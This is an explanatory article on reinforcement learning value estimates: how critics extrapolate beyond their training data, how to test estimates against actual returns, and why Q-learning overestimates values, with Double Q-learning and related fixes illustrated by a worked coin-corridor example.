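# When Learned Value Estimates Fail Outside the Training Distribution

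## What a value estimate is and when it leaves its training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Many agents contain a part that predicts how much reward is still to come, either from the current situation or from a particular action in it. That prediction is a value estimate. A reading is a value estimate that someone takes from a trained agent in order to learn something from it. Readings are often accurate in situations like those in training. In other situations, the same part of the agent still produces a number, but someone looking at the number alone can't tell that it has no experience behind it, and so can't tell whether to believe it.

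### Return, value and a corridor with a coin

At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The running example is an agent in a corridor with a coin at the right end. The agent can move one cell left or right at each step. Taking the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one complete run), and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. An agent that starts d steps from the coin and walks straight to it collects the reward on its d-th step, after d − 1 discounts, so its return is 10 × 0.9^(d−1). The return is 10 at one step from the coin, 9 at two, 8.1 at three, 7.29 at four and about 6.56 at five.

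The designer chooses the discount, γ, and that choice changes what the values mean. With γ = 0, only the cell next to the coin would have any value. With γ = 1, every cell would be worth 10, so the values would give no guidance about which way to step, as Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* using a very similar five-cell grid. A value of 6.56 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the discount.

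The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a stated policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) includes the policy in the definition because future reward depends on future actions. Five steps from the coin, V is 6.56 for an agent that walks right and 0 for one that always walks left. For the agent that walks right, Q(5, right) is also 6.56. Q(5, left) is 5.31, which is 1.25 lower, because one step the wrong way makes the trip seven steps long and the reward of 10 is multiplied by 0.9⁶.

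Values in neighbouring states constrain one another. The Bellman equation expresses this: the value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows,

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)],

where E stands for the average over whatever is random in the policy and the environment. In the corridor, V(5) = 0 + 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. For the best possible policy the equation takes the highest-valued next action in place of the average over the policy's actions.

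### How an agent learns the numbers

An agent rarely has the true values and has to estimate them from experience. The most direct way is to wait for the end of an episode, compute the return and move the estimate part of the way towards it. This is a Monte Carlo update:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[G − V(s)],

where η, the step size, sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the current estimate for the cell at five steps is 6, η is 0.5, and the agent walks straight to the coin. The return is 6.56, and the estimate moves to 6.28.

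Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. It replaces the return with the reward of one step plus the discounted estimate of the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Suppose the agent's estimate for the cell at four steps is 8, which is too high. The target for the cell at five steps is then 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the estimate moves from 6 to 6.6, slightly past the true value. Learning from a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping, and it passes errors from one state to another along with correct information. The estimates rest on a known value at the end of the episode. No reward follows the coin, so the value after it is 0 and the last target is exactly 10. In Murphy's grid, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 1, the agent learns in the first episode that the last cell is worth 1, in the second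 that the cell before it is worth 0.9, and in the third that the cell before that is worth 0.81. TD learning needs several episodes to pass information about the reward back to earlier states, but it can learn from single steps, and its targets vary less than whole returns do when rewards are random.

Learning methods also differ in whose behaviour produces the data. On-policy methods learn the values of the same policy that chooses the agent's actions, while off-policy methods learn about one policy from data that another gathered. Q-learning, the best-known off-policy method, updates towards the value of the highest-valued next action, whatever the agent did next. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives the example of stored records that nobody can add to, as in medicine, where only off-policy methods work. An off-policy estimate may concern a policy that never acted in the training data.

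Agents also differ in how they use their estimates. A Q-learning agent has no separate policy and takes the action with the highest Q. An actor-critic agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which produces value estimates. Plaat describes them as typically two neural networks. The actor learns from the critic's estimates during training but can act without them afterward.

### Why a network returns a number for any input

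A table of values has one entry per state. If the agent never visited a state, that state's entry still holds its initial value, and a count of visits can identify such entries. Most modern agents use neural networks because there are far too many possible states for a table. A network computes each value from the input using one set of weights shared by all states, so it has no entries to inspect. The shared weights let it give sensible values for unvisited states that resemble visited ones.

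A network applies the same computation even when an input no longer resembles its training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains this geometrically. ReLU networks, a common kind whose units output zero for negative input and pass positive input on unchanged, divide the input space into regions and apply one linear formula in each. Training data determine where the boundaries fall. Beyond the last data, nothing creates another boundary, so the outermost formula applies without limit. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction away from the origin once they pass the training range.

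Suppose the agent in the corridor trained only in the five cells nearest the coin, with the distance d as the network's single input, and the network extrapolates in a straight line from its last two correct values, 7.29 and 6.56. Its estimate then falls by 0.73 per cell. At fourteen steps it returns 0, where the true value is about 2.5. At twenty steps it returns −4.4, where the true value is 1.35. The negative estimate is at least easy to recognize as an error, because the corridor has no negative rewards.

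Other networks fail less visibly. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets and measured how far each test set had moved from the training data by how well a small classifier could tell the two apart. The further the test set had moved, the closer the outputs came to one constant, roughly the best single prediction possible without using the input. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, which leaves the network's fixed terms to determine the output. If a critic in the corridor behaved this way, its constant would be the average of the five training values, 8.19, and at twenty steps from the coin it would return about 8.2 instead of 1.35. Rocha and colleagues argue that a plausible constant in the middle of the range may be the more dangerous failure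 because it arouses less suspicion.

It is not certain that critics behave this way. Kang and colleagues studied networks with high-dimensional inputs, found exceptions (including deliberately misleading inputs), and did not test critics. Their closest experiments used models that predicted an immediate reward for each available choice: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. For those models, the fallback constant favours abstaining, which is the cautious choice. In the corridor, the constant is not cautious, because the agent has only ever stood near a coin and so its average is high. Whether drift towards a constant does harm therefore depends on the constant.

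A network can also be right on inputs unlike its training data. Rocha and colleagues observe that a ReLU network extrapolates correctly when the true function is made of straight pieces and the training data reveal all of them. If the corridor had no discount and charged 1 for every step before the coin, the true value would be the straight line 10 − (d − 1), and a network that learned it in five cells could be right at fifty. With the discount, the true value is a curve, so the network's linear extension is wrong.

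### Four ways to leave the training distribution

The training distribution is the set of states and actions the agent encountered in training, with the frequency of each. A situation can depart from this distribution in four ways, which call for different checks, so calling it "out of distribution" does not identify what is wrong with the value estimate there.

The first is an unseen action in a familiar state. If every agent in a record of the corridor walked right, the cell at five steps is familiar, but the record doesn't constrain Q(5, left), and a network may return 3 or 8 for it. An error here can do damage even if the agent never steps left, because learning uses the estimate. *SMAC* (2026) describes how this can happen when agents learn from a fixed dataset. When the agent forms a TD target, its policy may choose an action missing from the data, and an overestimate for that action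 raises the target for the preceding state. The estimates for familiar actions can then become wrong too.

The simplest case is an unseen state, as when an agent trains within five cells of the coin and then starts twenty cells away. *RAD* (2025) deliberately creates this situation in one experiment. Its training set leaves out every trajectory that enters the bottom-right region of the environment, and the test episodes begin inside that region. The experiment measures how well policies perform from there, but good performance would not show that the value estimates were right, because an agent can walk towards the coin from twenty cells away even if its critic returns −4.4 at every step.

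Poor estimates for rare states are harder to notice because the states do appear in the training data. Murphy gives the condition for tabular Q-learning to reach the correct values: the agent must visit every state-action pair infinitely often, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Real training stops well short of that. With a table that starts at 0, a step size of 0.1 and Monte Carlo updates, three visits bring the cell at five steps to 1.78, and fifty bring it to 6.53. A network can improve its estimate for a rare state by generalising from neighbouring states, but this misleads if the rare state does not resemble them. Its training objective also gives the rare state little weight. If the estimate is off by 5 for one state in ten thousand, the average squared error over the data rises by only 0.0025, which is too little to see on a training curve.

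Finally, every feature of a state may be familiar while their combination is new. Suppose the corridor has a gate. In training, the gate is open when the agent has no key and shut when it has one, and the agent reaches the coin either way. If the agent then meets a shut gate without a key, it cannot reach the coin, so the true value is 0. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that Q-values were similar in familiar states and in states with new combinations of objects, and interprets this as a sign that the Q-function had memorised. A critic that did the same would return about 6.56 at the shut gate. A more exploratory policy or a larger dataset would not help, because the training environment does not contain this combination.

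These forms can overlap. A new combination of familiar features is strictly an unseen state, but it deserves separate treatment because the usual test for unfamiliar inputs looks for strange features and finds none.

### A forecast of reward, or evidence of what the agent is after

People use value estimates for two purposes. One is to forecast reward. If the critic returns 6.56 in some state, for example, the agent should collect about 6.56 in discounted reward from there. The other is to infer the agent's goals, on the reasoning that an agent trained for reward will assign high values to whatever it pursues. Some theory supports this second use. Gammelli and colleagues write that the reward signal defines the agent's goal, and Murphy quotes the "reward hypothesis" that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward, though he adds that its truth depends on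 what one means by "goals and purposes".

Q-values can be wrong as forecasts and still lead the agent to the right actions. Adding 5 to every Q-value in the corridor makes every forecast wrong by 5, but a Q-learning agent still walks right because its choice depends on how the actions rank, and that doesn't change. A smaller error on one action can do more harm. Raising only Q(5, left) from 5.31 to 6.71 ranks left above right in state 5, so the agent turns round.

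If the coin is removed and the agent stands five cells from the right end, the estimate might still be 6.56. That forecast is wrong, since the return is 0, but it might be evidence that the estimate follows the agent's position in the corridor and not the coin. However, the network never saw an empty corridor, and 6.56 may be only its usual output for a familiar-looking floor and wall, in which case we can infer little from it about any goal. The inference also depends on the type of agent. A Q-learning agent uses its value estimates to choose actions, so a value attached to the end wall will lead it there. In an actor-critic agent, the actor may have learned to look for coins while the critic learned to measure distance from the wall. Because an agent can keep its skills and use them for the wrong goal, it is tempting to infer goals from value estimates, but a mistaken inference is also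 more serious.

So an estimate of 8.2 for a cell the agent never visited could be a sound estimate for a cell about three steps from the coin, the average of the training data, or the result of an overestimated action further along the corridor. We can't tell which from the number alone. But we can at least test it as a forecast by starting the agent in that cell, letting it follow the policy the estimate refers to, and comparing the discounted reward it collects with 8.2.

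## Checking a value estimate against what actually happens

A value estimate predicts the average return from a state, so a single run can't confirm or refute it. Testing it means averaging the returns of many runs from that state and comparing the result with the estimate. The runs must use the same policy, reward and discount that the estimate assumes, or an accurate estimate can look wrong.

### Settle what the number refers to

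A Q-learning estimate is for the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action. During training, the agent usually also explores by sometimes acting at random. Suppose the agent in a long corridor steps in a random direction one time in ten. From five cells away it collects about 6.2 on average, while a correct Q-learning estimate is 6.56. Exploration has to be off during the test, or this correct estimate will look too high.

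This mismatch also complicates published measurements. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, trained simulated robots with a setting that moves the critic's target from the current policy's value towards the best policy's value. They measured the critic's bias against Monte Carlo returns and found that it grew as the target moved. Some of this bias is real overestimation, which they also produced in a tiny environment where the true values are known. But if the returns come from the current policy, part of the measured bias reflects the difference in value between that policy and the best one.

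Even a much stronger model makes a poor critic without information about the model whose value it is estimating. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to estimate the chance that a weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, would correctly finish a partly written maths solution. The mean squared error was 0.164, and it fell to 0.129 when the prompt included facts about the weaker model, such as its size and average success rate. A critic built from Qwen3-8B-Base and trained on actual outcomes had an error of 0.051.

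Because large models are slow to run, *ProAct* (2026) uses random play instead. It reports that a 4-billion-parameter language model needs 3 to 6 seconds per step, while random play completes over 1,000 runs of the game 2048 in under 3 seconds. Random play may give a useful training signal, but it can't test an interpretation of the value estimate that refers to the language model. In the corridor, an agent that starts five cells away and steps at random earns about 1.1 on average.

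Many training programs also alter rewards before they reach the critic. If the program clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a correct critic returns 0.656 at five steps from the coin, which looks like a tenfold underestimate when compared with the unclipped return of 6.56. If there is only one coin, the tester can correct for this by multiplying by 10. If there is a second coin worth 1, the estimate can't be converted back, because both coins now count as 1. The tester then has to clip the rewards of the test runs too, and can check only how well the critic predicts the clipped return. Normalised rewards, which the program divides by a running measure of their size, can be converted back with the divisor that was in use at the time. Some methods add terms to the reward. Soft actor-critic, a common method for robot control, adds one for the randomness of the policy, as Omura and colleagues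 note, so its critic doesn't predict the plain return.

Game scores and success rates usually ignore the discount. The agent in the corridor scores 10 however far away it starts, so a value estimate of 6.56 can be correct even though it is lower than the score.

### Choose the states

A test needs states from the training data, held-out states from the same environment, and states with the kind of shift the agent will meet in use. If the error is small on training states and large on held-out ones, the critic has overfit the training data. If the error is large only on shifted states, the shift is the likely cause. A tester who looks only at shifted states can't tell whether the shift caused the error or the critic was already inaccurate.

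*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same 500 starting states for every policy it compares. Since no policy gets easier starts than another, real differences show up with fewer runs. The paper keeps these states separate from those used to select a policy. Critics need the same separation, because the critic that scores best out of twenty on one set of states will look better on that set than it really is.

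A critic's error on shifted states also needs to be compared with a baseline. Shan and colleagues tested a conventional critic, which outputs a number directly, and found a mean squared error of 0.067 on maths problems like those in its training. The error was 0.131 on an easier set, 0.052 on a harder competition set and 0.058 on science questions, which they class as the largest shift. The errors were probably smallest on the two sets furthest from training because the model fails most very hard problems, so any low estimate is nearly right. A more informative score for each group divides the critic's error by the error of always predicting that group's average return.

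### Run the policy and compare

The tester now resets to each state and runs the policy. In a simulator, this means restoring the saved state and any memory the agent carries. For a language model, the state is the text so far, so the tester only has to supply that text and let the model continue.

Suppose the corridor has a trapdoor that sometimes ends the run with nothing, and the critic estimates a value of 8.0 for some cell. In 100 runs from that cell, about a third earn 0 and the rest earn about 8.5. The mean return is 5.6 and the standard deviation is 4.0. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a mean and the true value, is 4.0/√100 = 0.4. The estimated bias is 8.0 − 5.6 = 2.4, or six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With ten runs, the standard error would be about 1.3, and the same gap would be only 1.9 standard errors. That is weak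 evidence, especially if we test many states, because about one accurate estimate in twenty will miss by at least two standard errors through luck. The number of standard errors measures how sure we can be that there is an error, not how large it is. With 10,000 runs, a bias of 0.24 would also be six standard errors but would rarely matter.

The number of runs needed to check a value estimate depends on how widely returns vary. Sajed, Chung and White (2018), in *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions*, found that earlier researchers had used anywhere from 10 to 5,000 runs per state, with no guarantee that these were enough. They designed a rule that keeps sampling until it can guarantee a chosen accuracy. In Mountain Car, a simple driving task, the rule used roughly a thousand runs per state for 5% accuracy and ten thousand for 1%. In Puddle World, where penalties are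 large and erratic, it used about a hundred thousand for 5% and a million for 1%. The rule typically used 10 to 100 times more runs than necessary, so the true requirements are lower, but they still differ greatly between these two simple tasks.

Recent tests of language-model critics differ in how they balance the number of states tested against the number of continuations per state. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, start with 128 continuations from each point in a solution and add 64 at a time, up to 256. They stop early if the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends no more than 0.04 to either side. When the success rate is near one half, the interval still extends about 0.06 to either side after 256 continuations. Shan and colleagues test 14,190 states with 16 continuations each. The standard error with 16 continuations can be as high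 as 0.125, which is too large to judge the critic's estimate at any one state but adequate for an average over thousands of states.

Some tasks take too long to run to the end. If the tester stops each run after l steps, the measured return leaves out any later reward. Sajed and colleagues show that the missing amount is at most R γ^l/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount. With rewards of up to 1 and a discount of 0.99, stopping at 100 steps can miss up to 36.6 out of a maximum return of 100, while stopping at 1,000 can miss only 0.004. Without a discount, runs generally have to go to the end.

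One shortcut is to fill in the missing part with the critic's own estimate at the cut, but the check then relies partly on the critic being tested. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran 16 continuations of each of 256 partly written proofs. The critic's direct estimates differed from the mean final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.211 on average. Averaging its estimates 10,000 tokens further on reduced the error to 0.065. That figure makes the shortcut look more accurate than it is, because the averaged estimates and the mean final score came from the same 16 continuations, and any continuation that finished within the 10,000 tokens contributed its actual score to both.

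A physical robot can't return to an arbitrary earlier moment, so the fallback is to find the state in the records and average the returns that followed, either after the first visit in each episode or after every visit (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes this averaging for settings where the dynamics are unknown. In a continuous environment, though, hardly any state occurs twice, so most averages contain one return. And the records contain shifted states only if the robot has already visited them.

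Checking the estimate at the start of an episode doesn't require resetting to a particular state, since every run passes through a starting state. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) does this for simulated robots, comparing the critic's estimate at the start with the return averaged over 25 runs. DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, noticeably overestimated the return in most environments. Similar comparisons have also found overestimates in Atari games. The check doesn't cover states later in the episode.

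Some researchers replace the runs with a second network. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) takes its "true" values from a function fitted to 5 million state-action pairs from the current policy. Sajed and colleagues warn against this because the fitted function has its own bias, which is hard to quantify. In unfamiliar states, the fitted function is also open to the same doubts as the estimate it is used to check.

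### Choose a measure that fits the decision

Testing many states gives a value estimate and a mean return for each, and several metrics can reduce these pairs to one number. Signed bias is the average of estimate minus return. Mean squared error is the average squared difference. Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the returns, and runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse). Calibration error groups states with similar estimates, takes the gap between average estimate and average return in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

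Three faulty critics for the five-cell corridor, where the true values are 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56, score very differently:

| Critic | Signed bias | Mean squared error | Rank correlation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value 5 too high | +5 | 25 | 1 | 5 |
| 8.19 in every cell | 0 | 1.5 | undefined | 0 |
| Correct values in reverse order | 0 | 5.9 | −1 | 2.1 |

Signed bias suits someone who will add up estimates over many states, because errors that cancel in the measure also cancel in the total. Someone who relies on individual forecasts needs squared error, which also includes noise from the test runs. In the trapdoor example, the squared gap is 5.76, of which about 0.16 is noise. Calibration error matters for thresholds, such as a rule to call a human whenever the predicted chance of success falls below 0.2. Low calibration error is not enough, though. The critic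 that returns 8.19 everywhere is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold rule based on it would trigger in every state or in none.

When choosing between actions, only their ranking matters, and a critic with low squared error can still rank them poorly. Shan and colleagues gave critics eight candidate continuations of the same solution, estimated each candidate's value from 32 runs, and checked how often the critic's highest-scoring candidate was also the best by that estimate. The conventional critic succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and a critic that reasons in words before answering succeeded 33% of the time. Even a perfect critic would score below 100% because the estimates from 32 runs are noisy.

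Li and colleagues split a critic's squared error into error in each solution's average value and error in how the value changes within the solution. For example, if the true chance of success is 0.2 in the first half of a solution and 0.8 in the second, a critic that returns 0.5 throughout gets the average exactly right, and its whole error of 0.09 comes from within the solution. They found this pattern in critics trained with PPO, a standard actor-critic method. The success rate measured by repeated runs often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's estimate stayed nearly flat. They attribute this partly to training, which gives every point in a solution the same target, the solution's final result, and so penalises any variation between the points. Such a critic can tell good solutions from bad ones but doesn't show where a solution went wrong.

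How serious an error is also depends on the size of the true value. Sajed and colleagues give the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step, where one state has a true value of −1,000 and an estimate of −990, and another has a true value of −1 and an estimate of −11. Both estimates are off by 10, but only the second is badly wrong. The paper therefore divides each error by the size of the true value, adding a small constant to the divisor to avoid division by zero, and caps the result so that a few very inaccurate estimates don't dominate the average.

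### What an average can hide

Suppose a Go program's value network evaluates 100,000 positions. In 100 of them it predicts a 0.99 chance of winning, and the program loses every one. The error in each is 0.99, but these positions are only a thousandth of the total, so they raise the average calibration error by about 0.001. Grouping positions more finely by predicted value doesn't help. If the 100 positions fall in a group of 20,000 with predictions of 0.99, and the program wins 99% of the others, the group's win rate drops from 99% to 98.5%. If it wins 99.5% of the others, the group's win rate is 99%, which matches the prediction, so the measure shows no error.

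Random checks can also miss such positions. A sample of 1,000 positions has about a 37% chance of containing none of the 100. A tester therefore has to report errors separately for each kind of state, list the worst cases, and search deliberately for states where a confident estimate is wrong. This search matters most when an opponent can steer the game, because the opponent can then bring about positions that are rare in ordinary play.

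Wen and colleagues met a milder version of this problem in training. Their method replaces a finished run with the critic's estimate, but only on problems where the critic has already been accurate. A problem qualifies when the critic's recent average error over all problems is low, its last error on that problem is lower still, and the model has solved the problem at least once. In one experiment they dropped the per-problem conditions and used the critic's estimate on every problem once its overall average error was low. The model's score on a set of olympiad proofs fell from 13.6% to 13.1% over ten training steps, while a comparable run with the per-problem conditions reached 15.3%. At that point only 18% of the sampled problems qualified individually. The gap is about two points at one checkpoint, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Their main method also runs a quarter of the qualified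 problems to the end, which lets them notice if the critic gets worse.

### When nobody can run the policy

Where trying out a policy is unacceptable, the tester has only records of what another policy did. Importance sampling reweights those records. Each recorded run gets a weight equal to the product, over its steps, of

π(a|s) / π_b(a|s),

where π is the policy under test and π_b is the one that made the records. Runs that the tested policy would have been likely to produce count for more.

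Suppose the records come from an agent that steps left or right with equal probability, and the tester wants to estimate the value of always walking right from five cells away. Only 1 run in 32 consists of five steps to the right. That run gets a weight of 32 and the others get 0, so the average of weight times return is correct in expectation. But 100 records contain only about three such runs, so the standard error is about 3.7 on a true value of 6.56. From twenty cells away, only about one run in a million goes right at every step.

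Several variants reduce this noise. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, and in the corridor it gives 6.56 as soon as the records contain one match. A per-decision version, which Murphy describes, weights each reward only by the choices that came before it. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating π_b from the same records often gives a smaller error than using its true probabilities. If an agent with even odds of stepping right happened to do so in 60% of the records, using 0.6 corrects for the chance variation in that sample. None of these variants helps if the recorded agent never took an action that the tested policy would take.

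Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a Q-function on the records by TD learning, with the tested policy choosing the next action in each target, and then averages the resulting values. It avoids long products of weights, so it works better on long episodes. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers both approaches and hybrids of the two. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), FQE did surprisingly well in a comparison of 33 methods, and another study found it good enough for choosing between training settings, which requires only a correct ranking.

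Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) can repeat the errors of the critic it is used to check. Like other TD learning from fixed records, it can build its targets on estimated values of actions that the records lack. If the critic learned from the same records with a similar network, both may extrapolate in the same way and produce the same wrong value. The risk is greatest when the policy chose the action because the critic overrated it.

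*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) trains agents to look up insurers' coverage rules and applies both weighted importance sampling and FQE to the training data of four policies. The same two policies had the lowest estimates under both methods, but the top-ranked policy differed, and the two estimates for the same policy differed by factors of eight to forty. The policy that ranked first under FQE earned a positive return when it was run, although its estimated value was negative under both methods.

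## Overestimation from always picking the highest estimate

A critic can overestimate the return even in states the agent has visited thousands of times. One cause is that Q-learning builds each target from the highest-valued next action, and when the estimates contain errors, the highest one is more likely to be too high. This overestimation bias can arise without unfamiliar inputs, but it tends to be worst where data are thin, and bootstrapping spreads it from there to the values of well-visited states.

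### Why the highest of several estimates is too high

Suppose a state has two actions, both worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. The higher estimate is −1 only when both are −1, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is +1, so its average is 0.5.

The general argument is short. Let X₁, …, X_m be estimates of the values of m actions, and let each be unbiased, so that the average of X_k is the true value q_k. The highest estimate is at least as large as any particular estimate. Averaging both sides gives E[max X] ≥ q_k for every action k. This includes the best action, so

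E[max X] ≥ max q.

The two sides are equal only if the best action always has the highest estimate.

If all actions have the same true value and the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56σ on average for two actions, 1.54σ for ten and 2.51σ for a hundred. A clear gap between the actions' true values reduces this bias. Five cells from the coin, moving right is worth 6.56 and moving left 5.31. With noise of standard deviation 1 on each estimate, the higher estimate is too high by 0.15 on average, and with noise of 0.25 the bias is close to zero. The bias also disappears if the error is identical for all actions, because picking the highest estimate then no longer favors actions with larger positive errors.

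Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of the effect for errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. One Q-learning target is then too high by at most

γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

on average, and it reaches this limit when all m actions are equally good. That is a third of γε for two actions and 0.82γε for ten. They expected navigation tasks to come close to the limit, since many small movements lead to nearly equivalent places, and games to stay well below it, since few moves are good.

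Fitting errors can cause overestimation even without random rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers ten actions that have the same true value as one another in each state. It fits a polynomial to each action's exact values at a different sample of states. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched every sampled point, but it made larger errors between them and so overestimated more. A critic can therefore have no error on its training states and still overestimate between them.

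More data shrink the bias slowly. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, proved a lower bound for a small episodic problem in which one step leads to a choice among k actions, each with Gaussian rewards of the same mean and standard deviation σ. After N·k sufficiently varied tries, the estimate for the first step is too high by at least

γ/√(π ln 2) × σ√(ln k)/√N.

For two actions, this formula gives the exact bias, 0.56γσ/√N. For ten actions, it gives 1.03γσ/√N, about two thirds of the exact bias. Halving the bias takes four times as much data.

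### How a small bias grows through bootstrapping

Suppose the maximum adds a bias b every time learning computes a target. If the next state's value is already too high by e, the new target is too high by γ(e + b). Repeated over many updates, the error settles where e = γ(e + b), which gives

e = γb/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 this is 9b, and at γ = 0.99 it is 99b. The calculation assumes that the task never ends and that every backup (an update from a next state's estimate) adds fresh noise. In the corridor, the last target is exactly 10, so the error five cells away would be 3.1b. Noise in a single state would fade, adding only γᵏb to a state k steps earlier. In a table the noise can eventually average out, but a network usually retains some error, so taking the maximum keeps causing overestimation.

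Even when values are stored in a table, overestimates can take very long to correct. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) simulates a roulette player who can place one of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or walk away with nothing. Using a discount of 0.95 and a standard step size, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 rounds of updates. A step size that shrank more slowly brought this down to about $9.60, still far too high. Walking away ends the game, so no maximum enters its target and its value stays at 0, which means an agent following these estimates would never stop betting.

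Thrun and Schwartz derived a condition for this kind of failure. They expect Q-learning to fail if γ > 1/(1 + c), where the goal's reward is 1 and every backup adds a bias of c. This is equivalent to γc/(1 − γ) > 1, which means the accumulated bias exceeds the goal's reward. For the coin worth 10, that happens when c exceeds 1.11. The value of walking about forever then looks higher than 10, so an agent next to the coin steps away from it. In their experiment, a simulated robot with five actions had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and learning failed completely at discounts of 0.98 and above. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1.

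### Selecting with one estimate and evaluating with another

The bias arises because the same errors decide which action looks best and what that action appears to be worth. Double Q-learning separates the two. The agent keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and after each step it picks one at random to update. If it picks Q_A, it finds the action a* with the highest value in Q_A for the next state, looks up the value of a* in Q_B, and moves Q_A(s, a) towards

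r + γQ_B(s′, a*).

If it picks Q_B, the two tables swap roles. To act, it can use the average of the two tables. Since the tables learn from different experience, a chance error that makes a* look best in Q_A does not also appear in Q_B.

The method replaces a bias that is never negative with one that is never positive. If Q_B is unbiased and independent of Q_A, its average estimate for a*, the action Q_A selected, is that action's true value, which can't exceed the value of the best action. Van Hasselt proved that the bias is zero if Q_A always selects one of the best actions and negative otherwise. In the corridor, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each table, Q_A selects left in the fifth cell about 19% of the time. Averaged over all draws of the noise, the double estimate is too low by 0.24, whereas the single estimate was too high by 0.15.

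The underestimate may also have a limit. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) cites van Hasselt's conjecture that, for a single choice among m actions whose estimates have noise σ in both tables, the bias stays above −σ√m. This bound allows a larger underestimate when there are more actions or more noise.

### Estimated and true values in Atari games

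DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network, already contains a second set of values. Its target network is a copy of the main network that is updated only at intervals, which keeps the targets stable. DQN uses the target network both to select and to evaluate the next action. Double DQN, introduced by van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, selects the action with the main network, evaluates it with the target network, and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

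"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared DQN and Double DQN on 49 Atari games, with a discount of 0.99 and rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. During training, the paper averaged each agent's value estimates over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps. After training, it ran the best policy and averaged the discounted return that actually followed each visited state. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its estimates rose so far that the plots needed a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell as the estimates climbed. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the measured returns, and its learning was more stable.

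Double DQN's median score was 114.7%, compared with 93.5% for DQN, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Scores did not improve in every game, and Centipede's fell from 63% to 21%.

Double DQN only partly separates choosing an action from estimating its value, because the target network is an older copy of the main network and shares many of its errors. Just after each refresh, the two networks are identical and the method is ordinary Q-learning again. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, measured the remaining overestimation by comparing predicted values with the actual returns in completed evaluation episodes. Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games, every one except Montezuma's Revenge.

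Nagarajan and colleagues then trained two Q-functions, each evaluating the other's choices, with shared hidden layers and separate outputs. This reduced the overestimation in 42 games and raised scores in 47. Two fully separate networks reduced it further and often underestimated values. Separate stores of experience reduced it even more, but combining them with separate networks substantially lowered scores. They conclude that less bias does not necessarily mean better play, because the changes that make two estimators independent also affect how well each one learns.

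### The smaller of two critics

Actor-critic methods for continuous actions can overestimate values even though they can't compare infinitely many actions to find the maximum. The actor learns by moving towards actions that the critic rates highly, and some of those ratings are too high by chance. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this produces overestimation if the actor's updates are small enough and the critic is not biased low to begin with. They also measured it in DDPG on two simulated walking robots. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly above the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes.

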